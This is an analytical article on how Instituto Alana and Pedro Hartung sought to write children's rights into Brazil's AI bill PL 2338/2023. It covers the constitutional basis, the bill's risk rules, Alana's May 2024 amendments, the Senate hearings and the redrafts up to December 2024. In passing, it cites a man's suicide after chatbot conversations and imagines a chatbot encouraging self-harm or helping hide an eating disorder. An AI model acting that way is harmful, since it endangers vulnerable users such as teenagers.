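# Pedro Hartung, Instituto Alana and children's rights in Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023)

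## The bill, the organisation and the constitutional duty to children

The bill PL 2338/2023 would give Brazil a general law on artificial intelligence. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. According to the Senate's official log, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the Senate approved a redrafted version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025. The bill sorts uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few, attach extra duties to others and put regulators in charge of the bans and duties.

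Instituto Alana, a non-profit organisation from São Paulo, has pressed Congress to write the rights of children and adolescents into the AI bill, most fully in amendments it proposed in May 2024. Pedro Hartung, a lawyer, is one of its leading public voices. Several of his colleagues have also spoken and written about AI for Alana, so the organisation's positions are not necessarily his.

### From advertising to algorithms

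According to Olbios, Alana began its work in 1994 in Jardim Pantanal, a poor district on the eastern edge of São Paulo. Alana now describes itself as a group of three organisations: the Institute, which does advocacy and communication; AlanaLab, a business that works in entertainment; and the Alana Foundation, a family philanthropy that funds research. The Institute is the part that lobbies Congress.

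Instituto Alana came to AI through its work on advertising. In 2006 it set up Criança e Consumo ("Child and Consumption"), a programme that campaigns for an end to all marketing aimed at children under 12. The programme could draw on Brazil's Consumer Protection Code of 1990, which forbids suppliers to exploit a customer's weakness or ignorance due to age. In 2014 Conanda, the national council for the rights of children and adolescents, classed advertising intended to persuade children to consume as abusive.

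The advertising then moved online, where it relies on data about the person watching. Instituto Alana's *Inteligência Artificial para a prioridade absoluta dos direitos e do melhor interesse* (2024), which contains the May 2024 amendments, explains that the programme took up privacy and data protection because digital advertising turns children's data into a commercial asset. In her slide talk *Sai desse celular!*, Emanuella Ribeiro Halfeld, who works on government relations and research at the Institute, argues that companies design for retention and engagement because more screen time lets them show more paid advertisements and collect more data to target the next ones. They do this with notifications, infinite scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendation. Personalised recommendation is already an AI system, so the campaign about advertising extended to AI regulation without changing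 its target.

The 2024 submission also warns of unfair profiling (inferring a person's traits or interests from data), unreliable information, and synthetic sexual images that use a real child's identity. It lists benefits too, including assistive technology for children with disabilities and new possibilities in education. Alana wants the law to steer AI towards those uses, and does not ask Congress in the submission to keep children away from the technology.

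Some of the concern rests on cases that Alana itself brought. Instituto Alana's *Relatório de Atividades 2024* (2026) describes a complaint about child influencers who promoted online casinos on Instagram. Instagram at first replied that the posts broke none of its rules. São Paulo state prosecutors, the national consumer secretariat and the federal attorney general's office then took up the matter. The report also describes children and adolescents aged 9 to 17 who earned cents on TikTok and Kwai for watching advertisements, liking profiles and sharing links, work that Alana says feeds AI systems. These are Alana's own accounts, and an investigation does not establish wrongdoing. But they show that Alana was already in dispute with the large platforms over commercial uses of childhood by the time the Senate was redrafting the AI bill.

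Alana had also acquired some official standing. It sits on Conanda, which in April 2024 adopted a resolution on children's rights in the digital environment that includes a duty of care in designing services. A dossier by Instituto Alana (2023) supported the candidacy of its executive director, Isabella Henriques, for the national council on data protection and privacy.

### Pedro Hartung

Hartung holds a doctorate in law from the University of São Paulo and has been a researcher at Harvard Law School and the Max Planck Institute in Heidelberg. He has also served on Conanda. At 14, around the time a court intervened in his parents' divorce, he volunteered for an association against child hunger, and Sesc São Paulo (2018) traces his later choices to that period. By 2019 he was coordinating two of the Institute's programmes, Criança e Consumo and Prioridade Absoluta ("Absolute Priority"). Hartung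 wrote in *A importância da participação da sociedade civil* (2019) that Prioridade Absoluta aimed to make Article 227 of the Constitution visible and effective.

In January 2025 the public news agency Agência Brasil called Hartung the Institute's director of policies and children's rights. Later that year Rio2C's *Pedro Hartung*, a speaker biography for a creative-industries event in Rio de Janeiro, listed him as chief executive of the Alana Foundation and, more loosely, "CEO at Alana". XPRIZE, whose rainforest competition Alana sponsored, also calls him Alana's CEO. He probably moved from running the Institute's policy work to leading the wider group, or part of it.

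Hartung's general argument has changed less than his job. In the 2018 interview he complained that people still see the child as an object belonging to the family, when they should see a citizen who holds rights. The distinction matters in practice for data protection, because the usual safeguard for a child's data is a parent's consent. UNICEF's issue brief *The children’s rights-by-design standard for data use by tech companies* says that parents often have no real choice, or face more requests than they can weigh, so relying on their consent creates an illusion of protection and moves responsibility from companies and States to users. Hartung has been a member of UNICEF's working group on data governance.

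The alternative is to place the duty on whoever builds the system, when they design it. *Children's Rights by Design in AI Development for Education*, by Henriques and Hartung, proposes that all AI affecting children, directly or indirectly, must put their rights and interests first, and treats this as a legal duty of private actors as well as States. Most systems that make decisions about adults also affect children indirectly, as when a model scores a mother's application for credit. Read literally, the proposal therefore covers almost all AI, and a legislator would still have to decide which duties apply to which systems.

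After Meta relaxed its moderation rules in January 2025, *Internet virou campo minado para crianças e jovens, diz especialista* (Ferreira, 2025) reported Hartung's view that the internet enlarges vulnerabilities that already exist offline. He said that Black children, children from poor outlying districts and girls are much more exposed to violence online. If he is right, a rule that treats all users alike will protect these children much less than others.

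### The constitutional duty

The Constitution already contained a principle that Alana could apply to the AI bill. Article 227 obliges the family, society and the State to assure children, adolescents and young people, "with absolute priority", rights including life, health, food, dignity, respect and freedom, and to protect them from neglect, discrimination, exploitation, violence, cruelty and oppression. Because companies are part of "society", the article provides a textual basis for arguing that they owe children more than compliance with ordinary statutes. Alana can also use the article's term "exploitation" to describe the commercial use of children's attention and data.

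The Statute of the Child and Adolescent (ECA), passed in 1990, implements Article 227. It defines children as people under 12 and adolescents as those from 12 to 17, and it is based on the idea of full protection (*proteção integral*). Earlier Brazilian law had dealt with minors mainly once they were abandoned or in trouble. Under the ECA, everyone below 18 has all the fundamental rights of an adult, plus the additional protection due to a person who is still developing. The statute also defines absolute priority, which means that children come first in rescue and relief, public services, social policymaking and the allocation of public money. These rules apply mostly to governments and their budgets. Using them to decide how a company must design software extends them in a way that the wording of Article 227 allows but does not explicitly state.

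Under Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, the child's best interests must be a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. This standard is weaker than Brazil's own because it allows other considerations to be weighed alongside the child's interests. However, it is useful to Alana because it applies to legislative bodies, so it binds Congress while it drafts an AI law as well as the people who later apply that law.

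Since 2008 the Supreme Federal Court has ranked human rights treaties adopted by the ordinary procedure above statutes but below the Constitution. This places the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which Brazil adopted by decree in 1990, below the constitutional status Alana credits it with. The difference hardly matters for the AI bill, because the Convention outranks it on either view.

General Comment 25, which the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child issued in 2021, is the most specific of these texts and the least binding. It gives guidance on applying the Convention to the digital environment. In paragraph 38, the Committee asks States to require businesses to carry out and publish child rights impact assessments, which study how a product affects children in particular. In paragraph 42, it asks States to prohibit by law the profiling or targeting of children of any age for commercial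 purposes, whether based on recorded or inferred characteristics. Both requests are concrete enough for campaigners to copy into a bill. No court can enforce a general comment as it would a statute. Alana says it took an active part in drafting this one, but the document's authority comes from the Committee that adopted it.

### How the 2023 bill works

A panel of lawyers drafted Pacheco's text. By early 2022 the Senate had three AI bills before it, including one that the Chamber had approved in September 2021. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), of the policy laboratory LAPIN, criticise that earlier bill for offering principles with little to enforce them, because it had no impact assessment and would have required victims to prove the developer's fault. In February 2022 Pacheco appointed a commission of 18 jurists to draft a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior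 Court of Justice, chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur. The commission heard more than seventy specialists, received 102 written submissions and delivered its draft on 6 December 2022. Pacheco (2023) then introduced the draft in the Senate as *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*.

The bill gives everyone affected by an AI system the basic rights to know that they are dealing with one, to receive an explanation of its decisions, to contest important decisions and to ask for human review. It sets companies' duties according to the level of risk.

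Before a system goes on the market or into service, its supplier must classify the system's risk in a preliminary assessment and keep a record of the result. This is often the only assessment made, although the regulator can overrule the classification, order a fuller study and penalise an assessment that is fraudulent, incomplete or untrue.

The 2023 text prohibits AI systems in its highest risk category, excessive risk. It bans systems that lead people into harmful conduct through subliminal techniques or by exploiting the vulnerabilities of particular groups, as well as illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by public authorities. It restricts, but does not ban, remote biometric identification in public places for policing.

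The bill allows high-risk uses of AI but attaches extra duties to them. It lists fourteen high-risk areas, including education, recruitment, access to essential services, credit scoring, health, criminal investigation and border control. The regulator can add to the list after public consultation. Companies in these areas must document how a system works, log its operation, test it, correct for bias and keep it under effective human supervision.

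They must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. A team with functional independence identifies the foreseeable risks and estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be and how many people it could affect. The team also records the measures taken to address the risks. Where harm might be irreversible, it must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. The assessment continues for as long as the system is in use, and the company must publish the conclusions but may withhold trade secrets.

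The 2023 text requires the executive branch to designate a single authority to coordinate with existing sector regulators, which later drafts expanded into a national system known as the SIA. The authority could suspend a system or fine a company up to 2 per cent of its Brazilian turnover, capped at R$50 million per infraction. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems are liable for damage regardless of fault, while those of other systems are presumed to be at fault unless they prove otherwise.

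### What the 2023 text gave children

Article 7 is the only provision that names children. It requires systems intended for vulnerable groups, such as children, adolescents, older people and people with disabilities, to be built so that those people can understand how the systems work and what rights they have. This is a demanding requirement for designers, since half of the young respondents to the 2024 TIC Kids Online survey, which Halfeld cites, agreed that the first result of an internet search is always the best source. But the duty covers only systems intended for such groups, and YouTube and Instagram are general services. According to Halfeld's figures from the same survey, 66 per cent of young users are on YouTube daily or almost daily, and 60 per cent are on Instagram that often.

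Other clauses cover children because of their age or vulnerability. Article 12 forbids discriminating by age or worsening a group's vulnerable situation. Article 14 prohibits systems that exploit weaknesses linked to age, but only if they induce behaviour that harms the person's health or safety or offends the foundations of the law. Article 17 makes education a high-risk area, including systems that decide admissions or assess and monitor students. This clause probably has the most immediate effect on children's lives. Article 18 lets the regulator treat an effect on a vulnerable group as sufficient reason to add a use to the banned or high-risk lists. Article 44 preserves rights in other Brazilian laws and in treaties, so the ECA and the Convention would still apply.

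Absolute priority and the best interests of the child do not appear in the bill. Children are also missing from the ten foundations in Article 2, which guide the interpretation of the rest of the text. In an August 2023 technical note for the digital rights network Coalizão Direitos na Rede, Azevedo and colleagues asked the Senate to add children to these foundations.

The larger omission concerns the business model that had drawn Alana into the subject. Content recommendation and targeted advertising are the first examples Pacheco gives, in his justification for the bill, of how AI affects people daily, yet neither is on the high-risk list. A company that profiled a ten-year-old to choose videos and advertisements could classify its system as lower risk, and would then not need an impact assessment unless the regulator intervened. Even a high-risk system would need only a general assessment,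 with no separate assessment of its effects on children.

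## What Alana asked the Senate to change in May 2024

On 24 April 2024 Senator Eduardo Gomes, rapporteur of the Senate's temporary committee on artificial intelligence (CTIA), released a preliminary substitute text that redrafted the whole AI bill. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and allied groups sent their response on 9 May. ITS Rio, a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, had finished its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) a day earlier and said in it that the deadline left no time to analyse every issue.

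Instituto Alana's response, also from May, is a long table that compares the Senate's draft with Alana's wording, provision by provision, and gives a reason for most changes. Alana submitted it in its own name, not Hartung's.

Gomes's draft already did more for children than Pacheco's text. Article 2 listed the protection of vulnerable groups among the law's foundations, with absolute priority for children and adolescents. Article 63 required regulators to consider, when defining high risk, the large-scale recommendation of content to maximise engagement. The 2023 list had left this out, and Alana proposed no change to the clause.

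Many of Alana's amendments have little to do with children directly. It wanted environmental law to apply to the testing of AI systems, and consumer protection to come before free enterprise in the bill's list of foundations. It also asked for more support for workers displaced by AI, arguing that a parent's unemployment harms the child.

### Principles and definitions

Alana asked the Senate to add the "rights and best interests" of children and adolescents to the foundation in Article 2, and their full protection to the principles in Article 3. It also asked that Article 4 include adolescents among its examples of vulnerable people, because the draft mentioned only children, older people and people with disabilities.

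Article 8 required systems intended for vulnerable groups to consider "their best interest" and to use simple, clear language. Alana objected that the best interests standard has a defined legal meaning and applies to children. Its version gave absolute priority to children's rights and best interests, and "maximum consideration and respect" to the fundamental rights of the other groups. It also required language suited to the user's age and cognitive capacity. The objection is sound, since a standard designed for people who cannot yet decide for themselves fits older and disabled adults badly. But Alana kept the 2023 text's condition that a system be intended for the group, so the article still would not cover general services.

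### High risk

The 2023 text listed which uses were high-risk. The April draft left more of that choice to the SIA, the proposed national system of regulators. Article 15 gave the SIA thirteen criteria, including the scale of use, whether harm is reversible and whether the system affects people from a vulnerable group. Alana proposed adding a criterion on whether the system could negatively affect the development or the physical, psychological or moral integrity of children and adolescents. It cited the special protection in Article 227 of the Constitution.

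Under this amendment, regulators would have weighed the new criterion with the others, which include a system's likely benefits, so a system that affects children would not automatically have been high-risk. Regulators would also have had to hold a public consultation before settling the classification. Companies would have used the criterion too, because Article 12 based their preliminary assessment on the same chapter.

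The draft's criterion on vulnerable groups covered children but didn't specify any harm, while its health criterion covered significant risks to health and physical integrity. In practice, Alana's wording would have helped a regulator act on harms such as compulsive use by 12-year-olds before anyone was physically hurt. However, its threshold is low, because a system need only be capable of a negative effect, and the effect need not be significant.

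Alana asked for a much broader change in the final provisions. Article 63 listed fourteen purposes and contexts, such as credit scoring and student assessment, for the SIA to consider when it regulates high-risk systems. Alana asked to add systems directed at children and adolescents, systems they "may access" and systems that affect their rights, arguing that AI affects children across many kinds of application. Almost any product open to the public is one that children "may access", though sector regulators could still make exceptions.

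### Prohibitions

Alana's most important new prohibition would have banned systems that use profiling, inference or emotional analysis, of individuals or groups, to target commercial advertising at children and adolescents. The draft had no such clause. Alana relied on paragraph 42 of General Comment 25 and argued that commercial profiling exploits children's vulnerabilities for the supplier's benefit. It added that Europe had already adopted the ban in its Digital Services Act. The European rule is narrower because it binds only online platforms that are aware with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. Alana's clause does not require that knowledge, so a company could not avoid the ban by never checking ages. The clause also does not explain how a company should find out who is under 18 without collecting more data about everyone. It would probably still have allowed advertising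 chosen by context, such as a toy advertisement beside a cartoon.

The draft also banned systems that enable or facilitate the creation of material depicting *infantil* (child) sexual abuse or exploitation. Since the ECA defines a child as someone under 12, a defendant could argue that the word leaves out teenagers. Alana proposed replacing it with "children and adolescents" and pointed to fake nude images of pupils in Brazilian schools, including a case in which Rio police identified some of the young people who had made them. The correction is easy to defend, but neither version specifies when a general image generator "enables" such material, or what safeguards would keep it outside the ban. The EU AI Act had no equivalent prohibition when it was adopted in 2024, but the EU has since added one. *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act, now lists ten prohibited practices, up from the original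 eight.

On manipulation, Alana rewrote two clauses. One banned subliminal techniques that induce people to behave in ways harmful to health or safety, and the other banned exploiting people's vulnerabilities to the same end. Alana's only stated reason was to bring the wording closer to the EU AI Act. However, the European text it quoted and linked to was the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which was three years old. Schoenherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024) reproduces a final draft dated 21 January 2024, so newer wording was already available. The adopted version, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, differs from Alana's in important ways. The clause on vulnerabilities shows how:

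| Text | Vulnerabilities covered | What makes the system illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft, April 2024 | Any, such as those linked to age, socioeconomic situation or disability | It induces behaviour harmful to health or safety |
| Alana, May 2024 | Those of specific groups, due to age or disability | It materially distorts behaviour, or induces behaviour harmful to health or safety |
| Commission proposal, 2021 | Those of a specific group, due to age or disability | It materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm |
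| EU AI Act as adopted, 2024 | Those of a person or group, due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | It materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm |

Alana's version puts "or" between two conditions that both European texts require together. Suppose a game exploits a nine-year-old's weak sense of money to sell her virtual clothes. Under the Senate draft, the game is legal unless it leads her into behaviour that harms someone's health or safety. Under the adopted EU text, it is legal unless it causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Under Alana's wording, it would be illegal if it materially distorted her behaviour.

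There is a case for that stricter rule, because commercial exploitation mostly takes children's money and time, and a ban tied to health and safety would usually not cover it. But Alana did not make this case. It presented the change as a move towards European law, although in this respect the change went further than European law ever had. The draft also did not define material distortion, and without a harm condition the phrase could cover a language app that uses daily streaks to keep teenagers practising. The wording needs to be precise because under Article 45 a company that supplied a prohibited system would face at least a fine and a partial or total suspension of its activities.

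Alana's rewrite also removed a protection from the Senate's draft, which covered any vulnerability and gave socioeconomic situation as an example. Alana's list is closed and omits it. A poor child would still have been protected because of her age, but her parents would not. The clause would not cover a system that identified families in debt and pushed them towards online gambling, although Alana's comments on displaced workers argue that family hardship harms children. Alana gave no reason for the omission, which probably came from following the 2021 text. The EU's final version covers social and economic situation.

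Alana asked the Senate to ban all autonomous weapons. The draft banned only those that lack meaningful human control, have unpredictable or indiscriminate effects, or violate international humanitarian law, and it set conditions for the rest. Alana argued that the bill excludes systems used only for national defence, so any weapons it permitted would be for use inside Brazil, against Brazilians. Citing the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, it said that Brazil has more homicide victims aged 19 or under than any other country not at war. The argument about domestic use is strong, but Alana also proposed deleting the paragraph that defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, which would have left the banned weapons undefined.

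Article 14 banned live remote biometric identification in public places, with four exceptions, mostly for policing. Alana endorsed the submission by Coalizão Direitos na Rede and the campaign *Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira* ("Take my face out of your sights") instead of proposing its own wording. Alana was concerned that these systems misidentify Black adolescents, whom the police already stop unfairly, and that constant monitoring restricts how children use the city.

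### Impact assessments and governance

Alana's other main demands concern what companies must do with systems they are allowed to sell. Article 24 sets out the minimum content of an algorithmic impact assessment, and Alana asked the Senate to add a description of the vulnerable groups affected and the specific risks to each, with particular attention to children and adolescents. This would make a child rights assessment part of the general one. Alana reasoned that a study of adults cannot replace one of children, because the same system may disrupt development that adults have already completed. It also wanted a mitigation plan with targets and named responsibilities, and a public justification whenever a company withheld findings as trade secrets.

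Alana proposed adding to Article 18, on the governance of high-risk systems, a duty to consider whether children are likely to access the system or be affected by it. It took the sentence from the Commission's 2021 proposal but changed "high-risk AI system" to "AI system" and applied the duty to all governance measures "in this chapter". The chapter also includes measures for lower-risk systems. The paragraph's place in Article 18 suggests that Alana meant only high-risk systems, but a regulator could read it either way.

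Article 11 required meaningful human oversight where a high-risk system's decisions relied on behavioural profiles, could have irreversible effects, or could endanger life or physical integrity. Alana asked to add risks to children's development, health or psychological integrity, citing the ECA's protection of both psychological and physical integrity. It kept the draft's exception, which waived human review if a company could prove it impossible and offered an effective alternative.

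Alana's proposed change to Article 29 would have affected the largest AI developers. That article set conditions for foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of data and adapt to many tasks. The change would have required developers to guarantee that the system does not incite, teach or favour conduct that is illegal or harmful to the health or safety of the user or others. This duty would have protected users of every age. Alana cited the risk from conversational models and linked to a news report of a man who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot.

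Alana's condition is very hard to comply with as worded. It demands an absolute guarantee, whereas the draft's own conditions refer to "reasonably foreseeable" risks and "appropriate" levels of safety. No developer can give such a guarantee for a system whose answers vary and whose users try to get round its limits. "Teach" is also broad enough to include an accurate answer about how a common fraud works. A duty to test for these failures and reduce them as far as the state of the art allows would have been easier to enforce.

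The last of these clauses covers serious incidents. Article 38 already required companies to report risks to life and physical integrity and grave violations of fundamental rights. Alana proposed adding risks to psychological integrity and grave violations of the child's best interests.

### The proposed section on children

Alana's largest addition was a new Article 50 with sixteen items, all addressed to the SIA. The SIA would work with the *Sistema de Garantia de Direitos*, the network of public bodies that protects children's rights. Alana drew the items from UNICEF's guidance on AI for children, General Comment 25, the ECA and discussions during Brazil's G20 presidency.

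Most of them are tasks for public policy. The SIA would consult children, families and schools, publish research broken down by age, race, disability and income, run complaint channels that children can use, and make sure victims get support. It would encourage the use of AI in education and health without letting it replace services provided by people.

Two items go further. One would have the SIA develop mandatory models for assessing how AI systems affect children's rights and best interests. These models could have bound companies, because Article 41 let the coordinating authority issue binding rules on how companies carry out impact assessments. But the item does not specify which companies must use the models, and Article 22 still required the assessment only for high-risk systems. A mandatory model would therefore have improved the assessments companies already had to do, without necessarily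 requiring new ones.

The other would make children's well-being a primary measure of the quality of any system they may access or that affects their rights. UNICEF had recommended this to developers, who can change what they optimise for. Alana wanted the regulator to do it, but did not say who would measure well-being, over what period, or what would happen if a popular product scored badly. The change would matter most for services that now measure success by time spent, and to assess those services the regulator would need data that only the companies hold.

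### A chatbot used by 14-year-olds

A company could build a general chatbot on its own foundation model without aiming it at minors, and many 14-year-olds could still use it for homework and to talk about their problems.

Under the unamended draft, these users had the right to know they were dealing with an AI system. The special rules in Article 8 did not apply, because the company did not intend the chatbot for children. As the developer of a foundation model, the company had to test for foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, involve independent experts, document any risks it could not mitigate and register the model. The company could show a girl advertisements based on a profile of her conversations, unless another law prohibited it.

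Regulators would have decided whether the chatbot was high-risk. Its large scale and its effect on a vulnerable group would have counted towards that classification, as would Article 63 if the company had designed it to maximise engagement. The company could have argued that a general assistant belongs in a lower category. If it lost, it would have had to write an impact assessment, but could have done so without examining 14-year-olds separately from adults.

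Alana's amendments would apply the advertising ban to the chatbot whatever its risk level. If the girl wrote that she hated her skin, the company could not use an inferred insecurity to sell her cosmetics. An advertisement chosen only from her latest question is a harder case. It resembles contextual advertising and also relies on an inference from what she wrote, and Alana's clause does not distinguish contextual advertising from advertising based on inferences.

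The chatbot would also have to avoid encouraging self-harm or explaining how to hide an eating disorder, again whatever its risk level. Under Article 69, the prohibitions and foundation-model rules would take effect 180 days after publication, and most of the law after 730 days, so the company would have to meet these duties about eighteen months before it owed any impact assessment.

Regulators would still decide how to classify the chatbot, though Alana's criterion on psychological integrity and development would make a high-risk classification more likely. If they classified it as high risk, the company would have to consider its young users in its governance measures and describe the risks to them separately. It might test how the chatbot responds to a lonely teenager over weeks, which a test of single questions would miss. Nobody could review every reply, so meaningful oversight would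 probably mean passing some conversations to trained staff. The company would also have a clearer duty to report cases where a user became severely dependent on the chatbot but wasn't physically injured.

### The objection about breadth

Children are likely to access most consumer technology, including search engines, maps, online shops and translation tools. If likely access by children triggers legal duties, rules written for high-risk AI could apply to nearly every consumer system, and small companies would face costs that large platforms can easily afford.

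ITS Rio criticised the whole draft on related grounds but did not address Alana's amendments. It argued that legislators should not fix risk categories without evidence of how likely and how serious the harm is, because they could presume effects that do not exist and leave other groups unprotected. It counted more than 20 obligations even for systems outside the top two categories, and cited a European estimate that high-risk uses take up 4 to 5 per cent of available investment. It preferred to grade risk sector by sector as evidence builds up.

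The best reply is that children spend much of their time on general services, which a test based on a company's intent would exclude. Such a test would also reward a company for not asking who its users are. The Senate already had a likely-access test before it in another bill, PL 2628/2022, on which Alana had commented in its *Manifestacao sobre relatorio do Projeto de Lei no 2628 2022* (2023). In Article 18, likely access would only oblige a company to consider children when it manages risk. If Alana meant the duty to apply only to high-risk systems, a company with few young users could record that fact and do nothing more.

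That reply works for Article 18 but not for Article 63, where Alana wrote "may access". A child may access almost anything online, so the phrase does little to help a regulator identify dangerous systems. The EU narrowed its own wording by dropping the reference to access. Under Article 9 of the adopted Act, in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, providers must consider whether a high-risk system, given its intended purpose, is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18. But a test tied to intended purpose could again miss the chatbot. Alana could have met the objection by requiring both likely access and a likely harm of the kind described in its own Article 15 criterion. That would still have covered the chatbot while excluding most of the maps and translation tools.

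## The Senate hearings, the redrafts and the vote of December 2024

Neither Hartung nor anyone else from Alana testified on the AI bill at the CTIA's fourteen public hearings, ten of which took place between 17 October and 1 November 2023 and four between 1 July and 4 September 2024. The Senate's log of Pacheco's bill lists the speakers at every hearing, and none of its roughly one hundred entries is for Alana.

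In his June 2024 report, reprinted in the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024), Gomes counted 83 speakers for 2023, but the log lists about 70, which leaves a little room for doubt. He also mentioned a debate in the full Senate with 16 speakers from the federal government, public prosecutors, academics and specialists, business and the commission of jurists. Those categories do not include advocacy groups, so Alana probably did not speak there either.

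### Who the committee heard

Senator Marcos Pontes, the CTIA's vice-president, requested the 2024 hearings and proposed 27 guests. His request, in the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião* (2024), names Google, the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), several start-ups and Sam Altman of OpenAI, but no organisation that works on children's rights. Five other senators asked for more guests. The log does not show whether any of them suggested Alana, because it omits the names they proposed.

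The hearing that mattered most for Alana's amendments, on 1 July 2024, dealt with risk categories. Four of its seven speakers came from CNI and other business associations, and a fifth had founded a start-up. Digital rights groups spoke the next day. The guests included Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a trade union lawyer and Reporters Without Borders, according to the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 18ª Reunião* (2024). On 3 July the speakers included the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat and the president of an association that represents children's writers and illustrators. It was the only organisation at any of the hearings with children in its name.

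Alana took part through a written submission in May 2024. This is its only known dated statement on the bill before March 2025, and there is none from Hartung in his own name. Few people could have read the submission at the time. On 17 May, ITS Rio complained in its *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024) that the Senate had received more than 2,000 pages of contributions in two weeks and published none of them. Gomes answered in his June report that a legislature, unlike a body running a public consultation, receives contributions, analyses them and decides. That fairly describes parliamentary custom, but the practice makes it very hard for an outsider to trace a clause in the redrafts to the group that asked for it.

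### The case against the bill, and the replies

Industry's main argument was about competitiveness. ABES (2023), the association of Brazilian software companies, warned the committee that the bill's strict liability and penalties would make Brazil's rules among the most restrictive in the world and drive away research. It said much of the European Union only consumes technology, and asked whether Brazil wanted to do the same or produce it. The Federal Court of Accounts, which audits the government, had also warned of excessive or premature regulation, and Gomes cited the warning in his June report.

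CNI sent its technology director to the July hearing on risk and a lawyer to the September hearing on self-regulation. Its influence outside the hearings is disputed. The left-wing news site Brasil de Fato blamed CNI, technology companies and right-wing senators for the committee's failure to vote on the bill in mid-2024. The log records only that Senator Marcos Rogério asked for a delay and that the committee postponed the item on 9 July.

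Some lawyers accepted the need for a law but thought this one tried to do too much. The transcript of the Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), held on 26 October, contains two versions of this argument. Marcela Mattiuzzo spoke for Ibrac, an institute for competition and consumer law. She pointed out that the bill scaled companies' duties to the level of risk but gave people the same rights against every system, with no guidance on adapting those rights to trivial systems. She also thought it odd to write detailed rules before Brazil had settled its industrial strategy for AI.

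Patrícia Peck, a lawyer who heads a digital ethics institute, wanted the law limited to essentials such as common definitions, principles and a duty on AI systems to identify themselves. She said that more than 21 countries had begun by regulating one part of the subject, and that risk is easier to judge in a specific area, such as cars or hospitals, than in general. As an example of a rule that could cause problems, she cited the bill's preference for collecting as little data as possible. A service trying to tell a person from an AI impostor might need more data, perhaps even a heartbeat. Gomes, who was chairing, seemed sympathetic. He joked that the law would have to be precise, minimalist and alive, because the subject could change completely between meetings.

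Laura Schertel Mendes had presented the drafters' position nine days earlier, in the Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). She explained that the bill deliberately combined rights with risk levels. A spam filter needs few rules, she said, while facial recognition can lead to imprisonment, and she cited a survey in which 90 per cent of the people arrested in Brazil through facial monitoring were Black. Her example justifies strict rules for policing but does not address Mattiuzzo's complaint, which concerned the rights attached to the spam filter.

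Digital rights groups denied that Brazil had to choose between regulation and innovation. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) argued that rules steer AI towards education, science and better public administration, and that developers who ignore discrimination at the design stage will entrench it. The argument had become more tactical by 3 December 2024, when Data Privacy Brasil published its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024). The note backed Gomes's latest text despite what it called setbacks for workers, and criticised pressure from powerful parts of industry. The group was partly defending the work of its founder, Bruno Bioni, who had sat on the commission of jurists, but the note also shows how much supporters would concede to get a vote before the year ended.

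### What changed between June and December

Gomes presented reports on 7 and 18 June 2024 and further redrafts on 4 July and 28 November, followed by revisions on 3 and 5 December. In *Complementação de Voto*, he set out the seventeen main changes in the November version and described it as more favourable to innovation. He wanted regulators to act more after the fact and less in advance, which he contrasted with a precautionary European approach.

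The November text weakened the preliminary assessment the most, changing this check of a system's risk from a duty to a good practice that companies may skip. Gomes's reasons are hard to reconcile. He rejected an amendment to delete the assessment, saying it was important for classifying risk, but in the same document he accepted part of another amendment that stopped it being a legal duty. The algorithmic impact assessment remained compulsory for high-risk systems, but a company that never classifies its product may not realise that it must do one, and the regulator has no record of the classification to check.

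Gomes also removed large-scale use from the SIA's criteria for high risk in Article 15. He said that most AI systems train on large volumes of data, so the criterion would cover too many of them. This confuses the amount of data used to train a system with the number of people who use it. Scale of use is one of the few signs that a general service reaches many children, even if nobody designed it for them.

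Education stayed on the high-risk list in a narrower form. The category now covers systems that play a decisive part in selecting students or that assess their academic progress, but not support or administrative tasks. A program that decides who gets a school place is still high-risk, while one that suggests exercises probably is not. The change spares schools paperwork for harmless tools, but it also removes tutoring systems, which a child may use for far more time than any admissions software.

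Other changes affected everyone. The right to human involvement in decisions now applies only to high-risk systems, which partly meets Ibrac's objection. Companies need to honour people's rights only as far as the state of the art allows. The bill no longer covers individuals who use AI, including generative AI, for non-economic purposes. It would therefore not cover a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate for no money, although other laws would still apply and the bill would still cover the company that supplied the tool.

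Gomes strengthened one protection for children. The November text bans any system that makes it possible to produce or spread material depicting the sexual abuse or exploitation of children and adolescents, or that facilitates its creation, whatever the company intended. Disregarding intent makes the rule much harder to evade. It also makes the unclear position of general image generators more serious, because a company can no longer argue that it built its product for something else.

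### How recommendation systems left the high-risk list

In his April draft, Gomes had only asked regulators to consider large-scale content recommendation when defining high risk. His later redrafts put it on the high-risk list. That would have required social media and video platforms to assess the effects of their feeds, including feeds designed to keep people watching. The category was removed between the reading of 28 November and the committee's vote on 5 December.

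Senator Marcos Rogério supplied the principle behind the removal. His amendment of 2 December (Rogério, 2024) covered rules on the circulation of online content that may affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI, and the approved text leaves such rules to separate legislation. The amendment is probably number 157, because that is the only one of the six Rogério filed that day that the committee accepted in full. The committee had left it off the list of 3 December.

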